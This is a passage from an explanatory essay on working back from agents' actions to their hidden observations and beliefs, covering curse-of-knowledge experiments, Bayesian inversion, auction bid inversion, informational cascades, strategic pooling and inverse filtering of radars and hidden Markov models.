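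guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × first group's forecast

If w is 0, the guesser ignored the extra figure, and if w is 1, the guesser treated it as if everyone had known it. For example, if the forecast was $3.00 a share, the actual earnings were $4.00 and the guess was $3.40, then w is 0.4.

The guesses were biased towards the actual earnings. Giving students the correct answer after each guess made no clear difference. The bias was about half as large among students who traded assets that paid out the first group's average forecast, apparently in part because the less biased traders were somewhat more active.

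In a later experiment, reported in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (2006), Loewenstein, Moore and Weber showed 66 business students short video clips that alternated between two nearly identical pictures, with a white flash in between. In one clip, a helicopter's shadow came and went. The students estimated what percentage of their classmates would spot the change without help, and got $10 if they were within two percentage points. Only 20% spotted it. On average, students estimated 30% if they hadn't received the answer and 58% if they had.

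The 30% is an average across two groups. Students who had missed the change estimated about 22%, and those who had found it by themselves estimated about 63%. Both groups seem to have taken their own experience as typical, which worked well for the first group because most people did miss the change. In another round, 19 of the 66 students gave up a 50-cent bonus to get the answer before estimating, and none of them earned anything from their estimates. The paper warns against applying this to every kind of question. For example, the answer to a trivia question can be so surprising that learning it helps people realise that few others will know it.

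The curse of knowledge is not always this strong. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated an experiment from Birch and Bloom's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs* (2007). Participants read that Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants then estimate the probability that Vicki will look in each container first. In the original study, those who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container 34% on average, while those who knew only that the violin had been moved gave it 23%. Across seven new experiments with 3,074 people in total, the effect was less than half as large, at 0.20 standard deviations compared with 0.47. In the largest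 of these experiments, the two averages were 22% and 17%.

When people predict what someone else will do, they can attribute their own uncertainty to that person, as well as their own knowledge. Samuel (2022), in *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?*, used a similar story about a man called Paul and a ball. Participants who knew only that the ball was in a different box gave more probability to boxes the story hadn't mentioned than did participants who knew exactly where it was. Paul had no reason to think the ball had left its original box, so the less informed participants seem to have attributed some of their own uncertainty to him.

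### When one's own inputs are a good guess

Filling in missing inputs from one's own situation is still often reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who are cooperating or competing are often in practically the same situation, and that two people who look at the same scene will very probably see the same thing. Camerer and colleagues asked a comparison group of 31 students, who had not seen the actual earnings, to guess the first group's forecasts. Their guesses showed no bias in either direction. These students lacked the same figure as the people they were predicting, so they had no extra knowledge to set aside.

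None of this conflicts with the proof. Suppose that in January the observer sees snow through a window near the depot, and that in nine out of ten such cases the robot's sensor also reads snow. The chance that the robot takes the tunnel then rises from 30% to 90%. The new information came from the window, which added to K, and the simulation only translated it into a route. Someone who assumed that the robot had the same view would say 100%, which is too confident but not far off. If the robot were in another city, the view from the window would be much less informative.

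One's own experience can also stop being a good guide. In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (2022), Tullis and Feder gave 131 students the same 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, the students answered a question, saw the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of people would know it without having studied it. At first, whether and how quickly a student could answer a question was a fairly good clue to how hard it was for others. As the students learned the answers, they lost this clue and became worse at telling hard questions from easy ones.

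The students relied on their own knowledge less with each round. If they had been unable to set it aside, they should have relied on it more than was warranted, and increasingly so as they learned. In a further experiment, reducing this reliance did not make their estimates more accurate. Tullis and Feder conclude that the students lacked good evidence about what others knew. That would also help to explain why people in a study by Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2020) projected their own views onto another person just as much when their attention was drawn to that person's perspective, both before and during a task. A teacher who has forgotten which parts of a subject are hard would probably do better to look at some beginners' answers than to try harder to imagine being a beginner.

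## Working back from an action to the observation behind it

An observer can learn about the weather at the depot by watching the real delivery robot leave, because its route depends on the real sensor reading. Running a copy of the robot doesn't provide this information. Suppose the observer sees the real robot leave in January. If it takes the tunnel, the sensor must have read snow, because only snow leads to that route. If it takes the road, the reading was either clear or rain. Those readings had probabilities of 30% and 20% beforehand, and the robot would have taken the road in both cases, so their ratio stays the same. The observer should now give 60% to clear and 40% to rain.

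This is Bayes' rule applied to a known procedure:

P(o | a) ∝ f(a | o) × P(o)

Here f(a | o) is the probability that the procedure takes action a on observation o, and P(o) is the prior. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for every possible observation and divides each result by the total. For a deterministic procedure, f(a | o) is 1 or 0, so the observer rules out the observations that would have led to a different action and scales up the rest.

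Random draws make the inference less certain. Suppose the robot again tosses its coins in the rain, so that it sometimes takes the tunnel then too. The January forecast of 35% for the tunnel consisted of 30% from snow and 5% from rain, so an observer who sees the robot enter the tunnel should assign snow a probability of 30/35, or about 86%, and rain about 14%.

The prior still matters after the action is known. With no coins involved, if the robot takes the road, the chance of clear weather is 60% in January but about 71% in July. The prior stops mattering only when a single observation could have led to the action. This is true of every action if the procedure is injective, meaning that it gives different outputs for different inputs. The robot has three possible routes for four readings, so its route can't always reveal the reading.

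### How much an action reveals on average

Suppose an agent receives one of eight equally likely observations, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. It takes action A on six of them and action B on the other two. After A, six possibilities remain (2.58 bits), so A reveals about 0.42 bits. After B, two remain (1 bit), so B reveals 2 bits. The agent takes A three-quarters of the time, so on average its action reveals 0.75 × 0.42 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 of the 3 bits.

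There is a shortcut. Mutual information is the same in both directions:

I(O; A) = H(O) − H(O | A) = H(A) − H(A | O)

The last term is the uncertainty about the action that remains once someone knows the observation. For a deterministic procedure it is zero, so the information revealed equals H(A), the entropy of the observer's forecast of the action, as it did for the die. Probabilities of ¾ and ¼ have an entropy of 0.81 bits, which agrees with the longer calculation.

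Computer security researchers use this identity to measure how much secret data a program leaks through its output. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) groups the possible secrets by the output they lead to, and defines the leak as the entropy of that grouping. *On the Compositionality of Dynamic Leakage* (2019) also measures how much a single run leaks. One of its measures is −log₂ of the probability of the output that occurred, which gives the 0.42 bits for A and 2 bits for B.

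An agent with only two possible actions therefore can't reveal more than 1 bit on average, however much it has read, though a rare action can reveal more when it happens. It also follows that an action reveals nothing to someone who was already sure of it. The delivery robot's lights are always on, so they reveal nothing about the weather. Its route reveals about 1.49 bits in January but only 0.16 bits in July, when the observer was almost certain that the robot would take the road.

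*On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) describes an alternative measure, min-entropy, which may be more relevant to someone who gets only one guess at the observation. It depends on the chance that the first guess is right. With eight equally likely observations, that chance is 1/8 before the action. Afterwards it is 1/6 if the agent took A and 1/2 if it took B, for a weighted average of 1/4. The chance has doubled, so by this measure the action leaks one bit.

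Randomness in the procedure reduces how much an action reveals about the observation, because H(A | O) is then above zero. Suppose the agent follows its rule 90% of the time and takes the other action 10% of the time. It now takes A with probability 0.70, and the entropy of its action rises from 0.81 to 0.88 bits, which makes the action harder to predict. But someone who knew the observation would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the action. Subtracting this from 0.88 shows that the action reveals 0.41 bits about the observation, about half of what the deterministic agent's action revealed.

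### Auctions, where the inference works

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. A bidder's private input is their value, which is what the object is worth to them. Suppose there are two bidders, and each one's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other's.

If the rival bids half their value, a bid of b wins whenever the rival's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b. A bidder with value v therefore expects to gain (v − b) × 2b. This is largest when b = v/2, so bidding half one's value is the best response to a rival who does the same. Anyone who knows this rule can double a bid to find the bidder's value. For example, a bid of 0.3 implies a value of 0.6. The observer doesn't need a prior over values, because the rule gives a different bid for each value.

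An economist with a stack of old bids usually doesn't know how the bidders' values were distributed, and the equilibrium rule depends on that. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, showed that the bids themselves can fill the gap. Their method uses the formula

v = b + G(b) / ((N − 1) g(b))

where N is the number of bidders, G(b) is the share of all bids that are at or below b, and g(b) is the density of bids at b, meaning how fast that share is rising there.

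The formula comes from a bidder's choice whether to bid slightly more. A bid of b wins with probability G(b)^(N−1), the chance that all N − 1 rivals bid less. Raising the bid by a small amount ε costs the bidder ε more whenever they win. It also raises the chance of winning by (N − 1) × G(b)^(N−2) × g(b) × ε, and each extra win is worth v − b. At the best bid, the expected cost equals the expected gain, so (v − b)(N − 1)g(b) = G(b), and rearranging gives the formula. In the example, bids are spread evenly from 0 to ½, so G(0.3) is 0.6 and g(0.3) is 2. The formula gives 0.3 + 0.6/2 = 0.6, the correct value.

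This inference assumes that each bidder knows their own value and that learning what the others know would not change it. The values must be independent draws from one distribution. The bidders must care only about their average gain, know how many rivals they face and how likely each bid is to win, and choose the bid that maximizes that gain. The economist also needs bids from enough comparable auctions to estimate G and g.

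If the bidders dislike risk, the formula gives the wrong values. Suppose the two bidders care about the square root of their gain, so doubling a gain is worth less than twice as much to them. They then bid two thirds of their values, and a bid of 0.3 comes from a value of 0.45. But their bids are spread evenly from 0 to ⅔, and for such bids the formula still gives 0.6. Collecting more bids wouldn't reveal the mistake, because bidders who were indifferent to risk and had values spread evenly from 0 to 1⅓ would bid the same way.

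Economists who estimate bidders' values from their bids can rarely check the results, because outsiders don't know the real values. Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, could check theirs because they used bids from a laboratory experiment in which the experimenters had assigned the values. They tried four models of how the bidders chose: the standard equilibrium, an equilibrium with risk aversion, a model in which bidders learn from past auctions, and one in which they make random errors. The standard equilibrium gave values quite close to the true ones once the researchers allowed the bidders to differ. That version estimates a separate distribution of bids for each bidder, so it needs many bids from each.

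Bajari and Hortacsu found this improvement by accident and aren't sure why it works, though perhaps some of the students got a small thrill from winning. Bajari and Hortacsu also warn that stakes in real auctions are much higher and that more can go wrong outside a laboratory. Still, the result is encouraging because they could compare the recovered inputs with the actual ones.

Even with the right theory, estimates from a limited number of bids can be rough. In simulations of 100 auctions with five bidders each, *Empirical Implementation of Nonparametric First-Price Auction Models* (Henderson, List and colleagues, 2011) found that, over some ranges of bids, the usual estimate assigned lower values to higher bids, which the theory rules out. The paper's remedy is to reweight the bids just enough to make estimated values rise with bids everywhere.

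Working back from an action doesn't always require equilibrium in the usual sense. *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (2022) studies bidders who have only limited beliefs about their rivals' bids and choose by a cautious rule. An observer can work back from the bids to a unique distribution of values, as long as a higher value always leads to a higher bid.

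### Values below a reserve price

Sellers often set a reserve price, below which they won't sell. Suppose it is 0.4 in the two-bidder example. No one who values the object at less than 0.4 has a reason to bid, so an observer who knows that a person could have bid but didn't can infer only that their value was between 0 and 0.4.

The inference still works above the reserve price. The equilibrium bid becomes v/2 + r²/(2v), where v is the bidder's value and r is the reserve price. A person with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.43 instead of 0.3, and an observer who knows the rule can turn 0.43 back into 0.6. Henderson and colleagues give a version of the general formula for auctions with a reserve price. Using it requires the number of people who could have bid, including those who stayed away, and they suggest estimating this with the largest number of bidders seen in any one auction.

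With less complete records, an observer may also be unable to recover values above the reserve price. *Identification in Auctions with Truncated Transaction Prices* (2025) considers an observer who sees only the prices at which objects sold. In first-price auctions, the same prices can result from different combinations of the share of bidders whom the reserve price excludes and the values of the remaining bidders, so the observer cannot tell these combinations apart, however many sales there are. The paper shows that in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the observer can recover both the share and the values.

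### Informational cascades

In an informational cascade, people act regardless of what they privately know because other people's actions outweigh it. Abhijit Banerjee described the idea in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research since then.

The simplest case uses balls and urns. An experimenter tosses a coin to choose between a light urn, which holds two light balls and one dark one, and a dark urn, which holds two dark balls and one light one. Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan take turns drawing a ball, looking at it in private, putting it back and guessing aloud which urn it is. Each wants only to guess right, and everyone hears the earlier guesses but doesn't see the balls. A ball matches the urn two times in three, so a light ball doubles the odds in favour of the light urn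 and a dark ball halves them.

Suppose Ann and Bob both guess "light". The table gives the odds for the light urn at each turn.

| Person | Before drawing | After a light ball | After a dark ball | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1:1 | 2:1 | 1:2 | Colour of her ball |
| Bob | 2:1 | 4:1 | 1:1 | Light after a light ball, coin toss after a dark one |
| Carol | 2.5:1 | 5:1 | 1.25:1 | Light after either ball |
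| Dan | 2.5:1 | 5:1 | 1.25:1 | Light after either ball |

Ann has only her own ball to go on, so her guess reveals its color. If Bob draws a dark ball, it cancels Ann's light one, and he tosses a coin. A guess of "light" from him is therefore weaker evidence than a light ball would be. He guesses "light" with probability 5/6 if the urn is light and 4/6 if it is dark, so his guess multiplies the odds that the urn is light by 5/4, from 2:1 to 2.5:1.

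Carol comes next. Even if she draws a dark ball, the odds are still 1.25:1 in favour of the light urn, so she guesses "light" whatever she draws. Dan knows her rule perfectly and can run it on both balls, but it gives the same guess for each, so he learns nothing from her guess and starts with the same odds she did. The same is true of everyone after him, so they all guess "light" and the odds never rise above 2.5:1, or about 71%.

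The first two guesses match 78% of the time, and the chance that no cascade has begun after eight guesses is about 0.2%. By a formula in the review, a cascade has a 5/7 chance (about 71%) of being right, compared with 67% for someone guessing from a single ball. If people could see each other's balls, a long enough line of them would become almost certain of the right answer, so seeing only the guesses gives later people a seventh of the possible improvement over 67%.

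*Steering the Herd* (2025) gives the exact condition for a similar model in which each person's signal is right with probability q. If the shared belief before a person acts is between 1 − q and q, the action reveals the signal completely, and outside that range it reveals nothing. With q = ⅔, the range is 33% to 67%. The same decision procedure can therefore let us infer the signal from the action on one turn but not on the next, depending on what everyone has already seen.

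Bob could help the others by being slightly overconfident. If he always guessed the colour of his own ball when the evidence was even, instead of tossing a coin, his guess would reveal what he drew. If everyone broke ties this way, cascades would be right 80% of the time. A little public evidence can also make guesses informative again. Suppose someone openly draws a dark ball after a cascade of "light" guesses has begun. The odds on light fall to 1.25:1, so the next person will guess the colour they draw, and their guess will reveal it to the others.

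Cascades depend partly on how coarse the actions are. If Carol had to announce a probability instead of a colour, she would say 83% after a light ball and 56% after a dark one, and everyone could tell which she had drawn. Bids in an auction reveal so much for the same reason. A few extra options may not help, though. Suppose people can answer 0, ½ or 1 and do best by choosing the number closest to the probability they believe. Ann believes 67% after a light ball and 33% after a dark one. Both are closest to ½, so she answers ½ either way, and the cascade starts with the first person.

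Even when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their choices may not reveal what they observed. In Banerjee's model, people search for one point on a line and gain only if they hit it exactly. Some have a tip about where it is, but the tip may be useless. Moving even slightly away from a point someone else chose would give up the chance that they were right, so people copy it exactly, even when their own tips point elsewhere.

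### What people do in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had volunteers play a game like this. The volunteers drew from a hidden urn, guessed in turn and earned money for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most of the periods in which they were theoretically possible.

People don't follow the theoretical rule closely. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments and found that the average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2:1. Someone trying to be right as often as possible would do so at any odds above 1:1. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that this analysis estimated how accurate the signals were, although the true figures were available. Using the true figures and 30,683 decisions, they found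 the same bias, but smaller: the average player went against their own signal when the probability that it was wrong reached 61%, compared with 68% in the earlier analysis. When players would have done better to contradict their own signal, they did so 60% of the time.

The bias can also go the other way. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) let volunteers watch guesses by people whose signals were right two times in three, as in the urn game. Some of the watchers had better signals, which were right six times in seven. A run of matching guesses held the evidence of at most two of the weaker signals, so these watchers should always have trusted their own. But when the guesses that contradicted their signal outnumbered those that agreed with it by four or more, the average watcher in this group followed the majority. These watchers would have earned more if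 they hadn't seen the guesses.

An observer working back from a guess therefore needs to know the rule that people actually follow. Suppose Carol goes along with Ann and Bob only 60% of the time when she draws a dark ball, and always guesses "light" when she draws a light one. A guess of "light" from her then raises the probability of the light urn from 71% to about 75%, and a guess of "dark" would prove that she drew a dark ball. An observer who assumed the textbook rule would ignore a guess of "light" and be unable to explain a guess of "dark".

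Researchers have started to test language models in the same way. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave models the choices of up to three advisers and a symptom that pointed to the right one of two illnesses 66.7% of the time. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) concerns groups in which each model's choice becomes an input to the others. If ten models in such a group give the same answer, someone who sees only the answers can't assume that ten separate pieces of evidence support it.

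### Hiding an observation on purpose

A strategy separates if each type acts differently, and it pools if different types act alike. In an auction with a reserve price, bidders who value the item above the reserve separate, while those who value it below the reserve stay out and pool. Carol's strategy also pools, though she isn't trying to hide her ball. An agent may choose to pool because it expects someone to draw inferences from its actions.

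Suppose a customer values a daily cup of coffee at either $6 or $4, with equal probability, and the seller doesn't know which. The seller charges $5 today and will set tomorrow's price after seeing whether the customer buys. A customer who thought only about today would buy if they valued the coffee at $6, but not if they valued it at $4. If the customer bought, the seller could then charge $6 tomorrow and leave them with no gain from that cup.

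Suppose a customer with a value of $6 foresees this. Buying today gains $1 and leads to a price of $6 tomorrow, for a total gain of $1. Refusing gains nothing today, but if both kinds of customer refuse, the seller learns nothing and will charge $4 tomorrow, since a certain $4 is better than an even chance of $6. The customer then gains $2, so refusing is better. Even a seller who knows this rule perfectly can't tell the two kinds of customer apart. Changing today's price doesn't help, because both kinds refuse at any price between $4 and $6, and both buy below $4.

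A seller who had the rule wrong could be misled by a refusal, which is worse than learning nothing from it. A seller who thought that customers considered only today's price would take a refusal as proof of a $4 value, and would be wrong half the time.

The entropy identity covers this case too. Both kinds of customer refuse, so the refusal has zero entropy and reveals zero bits. An agent can also hide its observation by acting at random, as the robot did when a coin toss decided whether it obeyed its card. Either way, the agent loses something because its action no longer fits what it observed. The customer who values the coffee at $6 gives up $1 today to gain $2 tomorrow. If they had only a one in four chance of coming back, hiding would gain them 50 cents on average, less than the $1 they give up, so they would do better to buy the coffee and let the seller learn their value.

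## Reconstructing a stream of observations from a sequence of actions

Many agents collect evidence over time and act only when they have enough. Someone watching such an agent sees what it does and how long it waits, and may want to work out every observation it made.

Suppose a program tests a pump for a leak once an hour. Each test has an 80% chance of being right, whether or not the pump leaks, and the pump's condition doesn't change during the tests. The program starts with a 50% probability of a leak and calls a plumber as soon as that probability passes 90%.

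A positive test is four times as likely if the pump leaks, so it multiplies the odds of a leak by 4, and a negative test divides them by 4. One positive test gives odds of 4:1, a probability of 80%, which isn't enough. A lead of two positive tests gives 16:1, or about 94%, so the program calls as soon as positive tests outnumber negative ones by two.

If the program calls after the second test, both tests were positive. If it first calls after the fourth, the results were either + − + + or − + + +. If it first calls after the sixth, there are five possibilities: + − + − + +, + − − + + +, − + + − + +, − + − + + + and − − + + + +.

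| Test after which the program calls | Possible sequences | Uncertainty left | Chance of this if the pump leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1 | 0 bits | 64% |
| 4th | 2 | 1 bit | 20% |
| 6th | 5 | 2.3 bits | 8% |
| 8th | 14 | 3.8 bits | 4% |

All the sequences in a row contain the same number of positive tests, so they are equally likely, and knowing whether the pump leaks wouldn't help distinguish them. But the call always reveals the program's current belief exactly, which is 94% in every row, even when many histories could have produced it.

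A second action would reveal more. Suppose the program also stopped testing once its probability of a leak fell below 10%. It would then have stopped after two negative tests, so − − + + + + would be impossible, and a call after the sixth test would leave four possible sequences instead of five.

### From state to observation to belief to action

Most of what agents keep track of changes over time. In a hidden Markov model, a state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current value, and an agent can observe it only through a noisy sensor. The agent turns its observations into a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and chooses an action based on that belief.

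It updates the belief in two steps. First it allows for the change in the state since the last reading, and then it applies Bayes' rule to the new one:

b′(x) ∝ P(y | x) × (sum over all earlier states z of P(x | z) × b(z))

Here b is the old belief, b′ the new one, and y the new reading. P(x | z) is the probability that the state moves from z to x, and P(y | x) is the probability of the reading y in state x.

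Suppose that a pump that isn't leaking has a 10% chance of starting to leak each hour, and that a leaking pump keeps leaking. If the program's belief in a leak is 50%, it first raises this to 55%. A positive test then gives 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 for a leak and 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 for no leak, so the new belief is 83%. A negative test would give 23%.

The order of the tests matters now that the pump's condition can change. A positive test followed by a negative one leaves the belief at 58%, while a negative followed by a positive leaves it at 64%, because the older test is weaker evidence about the present condition. A belief can therefore carry information about the order of the tests, which it didn't when the condition was fixed.

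### Inverse filtering

In engineering, filtering means estimating a hidden state from an agent's readings. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy (2019), in *How to Calibrate your Adversary's Capabilities?*, studied the reverse problem, inverse filtering, in which an outsider knows the true state, sees the agent's actions, perhaps imperfectly, and estimates the agent's beliefs about the state. In their main example, the outsider flies a drone past an enemy radar. The outsider knows the drone's position, sees how the radar directs its beam, and tries to work out the radar software's estimate of the drone's position.

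The outsider starts from the agent's initial belief, lists the beliefs that each possible reading would produce, and gives each one a weight:

weight of b′ ∝ P(action | b′) × (sum over earlier beliefs b of weight of b × P(reading that turns b into b′ | true state))

Suppose that the pump's condition is fixed and that there has been no call after two tests. If the pump leaks, the program's belief after two tests is 94% with probability 0.64, 50% with probability 0.32, and 6% with probability 0.04. The lack of a call rules out 94%. An outsider who knows that the pump leaks should therefore assign a probability of 8/9 to a belief of 50% and 1/9 to a belief of 6%. An outsider who knows that the pump is sound should assign 1/3 and 2/3. The two outsiders have seen the same inaction, but they expect different test results.

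If the agent's policy ignores its belief, P(action | b′) is the same for every belief and cancels when the outsider rescales the weights. For example, if a program calls a plumber on the first of every month whatever its tests find, its calls give the outsider no information about the test results. The outsider can still estimate the program's belief from the pump's true condition and the accuracy of the tests, but watching the program doesn't improve that estimate.

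Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy assume that the outsider and the agent both know how the state moves. They also assume that the outsider knows how accurate the sensor is and how the agent's beliefs lead to actions, and that the agent doesn't know it is being probed. A radar that knew it was being probed might choose its actions to mislead the outsider, much as the coffee customer refused a good price to hide how much they valued the coffee.

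Later actions can clarify earlier beliefs. If the program with the fixed pump calls after the fourth test, its belief after the second must have been exactly 50%, since a belief of 6% would have needed at least four more positive tests to reach the threshold. *What Did Your Adversary Believe?* (Mattila, Lourenço and colleagues, 2019) gives a general method for using later actions. It assumes that the outsider knows the agent's initial belief, as well as everything assumed in the earlier paper. In 1,000 simulated runs of six steps each, an agent tracked three possible states and took one action if its belief in the first state was at least 50%, and another otherwise. Estimates of its belief at each step had a lower average error when they used all six actions than when they used only the actions up to that step.

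Like the table of inputs and actions, the list of beliefs soon becomes too long to use. With three possible readings, it can reach about 3.5 billion entries after twenty steps. One exception is when the state moves linearly with normally distributed noise. The agent can then track the state with a Kalman filter, a standard method in navigation and tracking, and the outsider can use a second Kalman filter to estimate the output of the first. The outsider has to estimate only the agent's best guess, because the agent's degree of uncertainty follows a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on its readings. In other cases, the outsider can follow a random sample of possible histories instead of all of them.

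### How much the outsider loses by seeing only actions

An outsider who knows the true state can sometimes estimate the agent's belief more accurately than the agent can estimate the state. Suppose the agent measures a fixed quantity k times, with an error variance of 1 each time, and averages the results. The variance of its estimate is 1/k. Because the outsider knows the true quantity, they can predict the agent's estimate with the same variance before seeing any action, and seeing actions improves the prediction.

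Judging the agent's sensor is harder. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy compared the lowest possible variance for an estimate of the sensor's gain, which is how strongly it responds to the state, between an observer who saw only noisy actions and one who saw the sensor's readings. The minimum was higher for the observer who saw only actions, by a factor of about 22 for the weakest of four simulated sensors and about 73 for the strongest.

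When neither the outsider nor the agent knows the state, the outsider also learns it slowly from the agent's actions. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy considered two parties who take turns measuring a fixed quantity and watching each other's noisy actions. In the long run, the variance of each party's estimate is 2/k, twice what it would be with ordinary measurements.

*Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) describes a worse case, in which one filter takes the measurements while a second sees only the first's noisy estimates and feeds its own estimate back to the first. The variance falls in proportion to k^(−1/3), where k is the number of measurements, so a thousand times as many measurements reduce it by a factor of about 10 instead of 1,000. As the shared estimate becomes more certain, each new measurement changes it less, but the noise with which the second filter sees it stays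 the same size. Learning slows for much the same reason as in an informational cascade, although it never stops completely.

### When actions reveal beliefs exactly

A call to a plumber only roughly indicates how likely the program thinks a leak is. Suppose the program instead sets a repair budget every hour. A leak costs $1,000 to repair, and the program's loss is the squared difference between the budget and the actual cost. The best budget is then the expected cost, so a budget of $830 implies that the program thinks a leak is 83% likely.

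The outsider can now recover the test results one by one. In the model where the pump can start leaking, budgets of about $830 and then $581 mean that the first test was positive and the second negative. If the results had come in the opposite order, the budgets would have been about $234 and then $643.

*Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems* (Mattila, Rojas and colleagues, 2020) gives general conditions under which this works. The outsider must know the agent's cost function, and the agent must choose the action with the lowest expected cost. The cost must vary smoothly with the action and be convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl. The agent must also be free to choose any value. If the budget were capped at $500, every belief above 50% would lead to a budget of $500, and the outsider couldn't tell these beliefs apart.

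At the best action, a small change in any direction leaves the expected cost the same. This gives one equation for each number in the action:

sum over all states x of b(x) × (slope of the cost in state x) = 0

The probabilities must also add up to 1. The last condition, a rank condition, ensures these equations have only one solution. For each state, a column lists the slopes of the cost at the chosen action, with a 1 underneath. No column may be a weighted sum of the others.

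Suppose the pump can have no leak, a small leak that costs $1,000, or a large one that costs $2,000. A budget of $1,000 could mean that the program is certain of a small leak, or that it gives even odds to no leak and a large one. The rank condition fails because three columns of two entries can't be independent. In general, if there are n states, an action must contain at least n − 1 numbers.

The program could meet the condition by also booking labor. Suppose a small leak needs 3 hours of work and a large one needs 4, and booking the wrong amount carries the same kind of loss. The program would book 3 hours if it were certain of a small leak, but 2 hours if it thought no leak and a large leak were equally likely. The budget and the booking together would then show what the program believes.

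### Recovering the observations and the sensor

Once the outsider has the sequence of beliefs and knows the update rule, they can easily find each reading by checking which reading turns one belief into the next. Mattila, Rojas and colleagues showed that the outsider can often work out the update rule from the beliefs as well.

The identifiability theorem applies to models in which every change of state and every reading has a positive probability. It also requires the columns of the two probability tables, one for changes of state and one for readings, to be linearly independent. This excludes, for example, a sensor that is equally likely to give a positive reading in every state, and whose readings would therefore never affect the belief. Under these conditions, two different models can't produce the same updates from every belief.

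For each possible reading, the outsider only needs to see updates from one more belief than there are states, provided that the beliefs are sufficiently varied. With two states, any three different beliefs are enough. With three states, the outsider needs four beliefs, no three of which lie on a line when plotted.

The outsider doesn't know at first which updates came from the same reading, and trying every way of grouping them would take far too long. The paper's algorithm first solves an easier, approximate problem and then refines the grouping. If it succeeds, it recovers the model exactly, except for the names of the readings. For example, the outsider might learn that the first and third readings were the same and the second was different, without learning their names.

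Mattila, Rojas and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated models with three and five states, running it 100 times for each sequence length. It usually succeeded with about 50 beliefs, although their rough estimates of the number needed were 540 and 375. For the five-state model, a run with 50 beliefs took about 30 seconds. The algorithm received the beliefs directly and without noise, so these tests don't show how well it would work on imperfectly observed actions.

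The outsider can then compare the recovered readings with the true states and count how often the sensor was right. This works even if the agent has a poor model of its own sensor, because the algorithm recovers the model the agent uses, and comparing the readings with the true states corrects that model's errors. With enough data, the outsider will know the sensor's accuracy better than an agent that never recalibrates.

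Later work has corrected and extended these methods. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) allows for different readings that lead to the same belief. Suppose the pump test can read "damp" or "wet", and each reading is four times as likely with a leak as without one. Both readings change the belief in the same way, so the outsider must add their probabilities when weighing that belief. Even an outsider who knew every belief exactly could not tell which of the two readings the program had received. The list of possible beliefs still grows exponentially.

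*Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial Systems* (Singh, 2025) develops inverse filters for nonlinear state dynamics and non-Gaussian noise. Some of these filters also learn the model as they run, for outsiders who don't know it. In simulations, a more advanced inverse filter sometimes gave better estimates even when it was designed for a different kind of filter than the agent used, but it needed more computation.

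### Inferring what someone saw from where they walked

People make similar inferences from each other's movements. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student who leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. He can see a Korean truck nearby but walks past it to look behind a building, where he finds a Lebanese truck. He then turns back and goes to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he most wanted a third truck, a Mexican one, and had expected to find it behind the building.

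The paper models this as planning in reverse. The imagined agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and usually takes the path that best balances the food it wants against the distance. The model weights many combinations of beliefs and desires by how probable each one makes the observed path.

In the first experiment, 16 participants watched animated paths and rated how much the agent wanted each truck and what it had first believed was in the far parking spot. Across 73 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with average desire ratings and at 0.78 with average belief ratings. A simpler model, in which the agent always knew where the trucks were, reached 0.72 for desires but could not predict the belief ratings. A rule based only on the direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but worse on desires,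 at 0.62.

The second experiment is closer to inverse filtering, because participants knew what the agent wanted and had to infer what it had seen. The agent preferred food cart A to B and B to C, and it searched three locations until it found the best cart that was open. A and B might be closed, but C was always open. The 176 participants saw the agent's path but no carts, and rated how likely each of the six possible arrangements of the carts was.

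On one path, the agent looked north, then west, and returned north to eat. It can't have found A open in either place. If A had been in the east, the agent would have checked there before settling for anything else, so A must have been in the west and closed. B was therefore in the north and C in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, as did the model.

As with the pump, a longer history can leave more possibilities open. On one longer path, the agent looked north, west and east, and then went back west to eat. Three arrangements fit this path, depending on which carts were closed, and participants were less certain about the arrangement than they were for a shorter path.

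Across 19 paths, the model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.91. The correlation was 0.63 for the model in which the agent already knew where everything was, and 0.46 for one with no penalty for walking. It was 0.61 for the rule based on movement, even though that rule had 48 weights fitted to the participants' answers.

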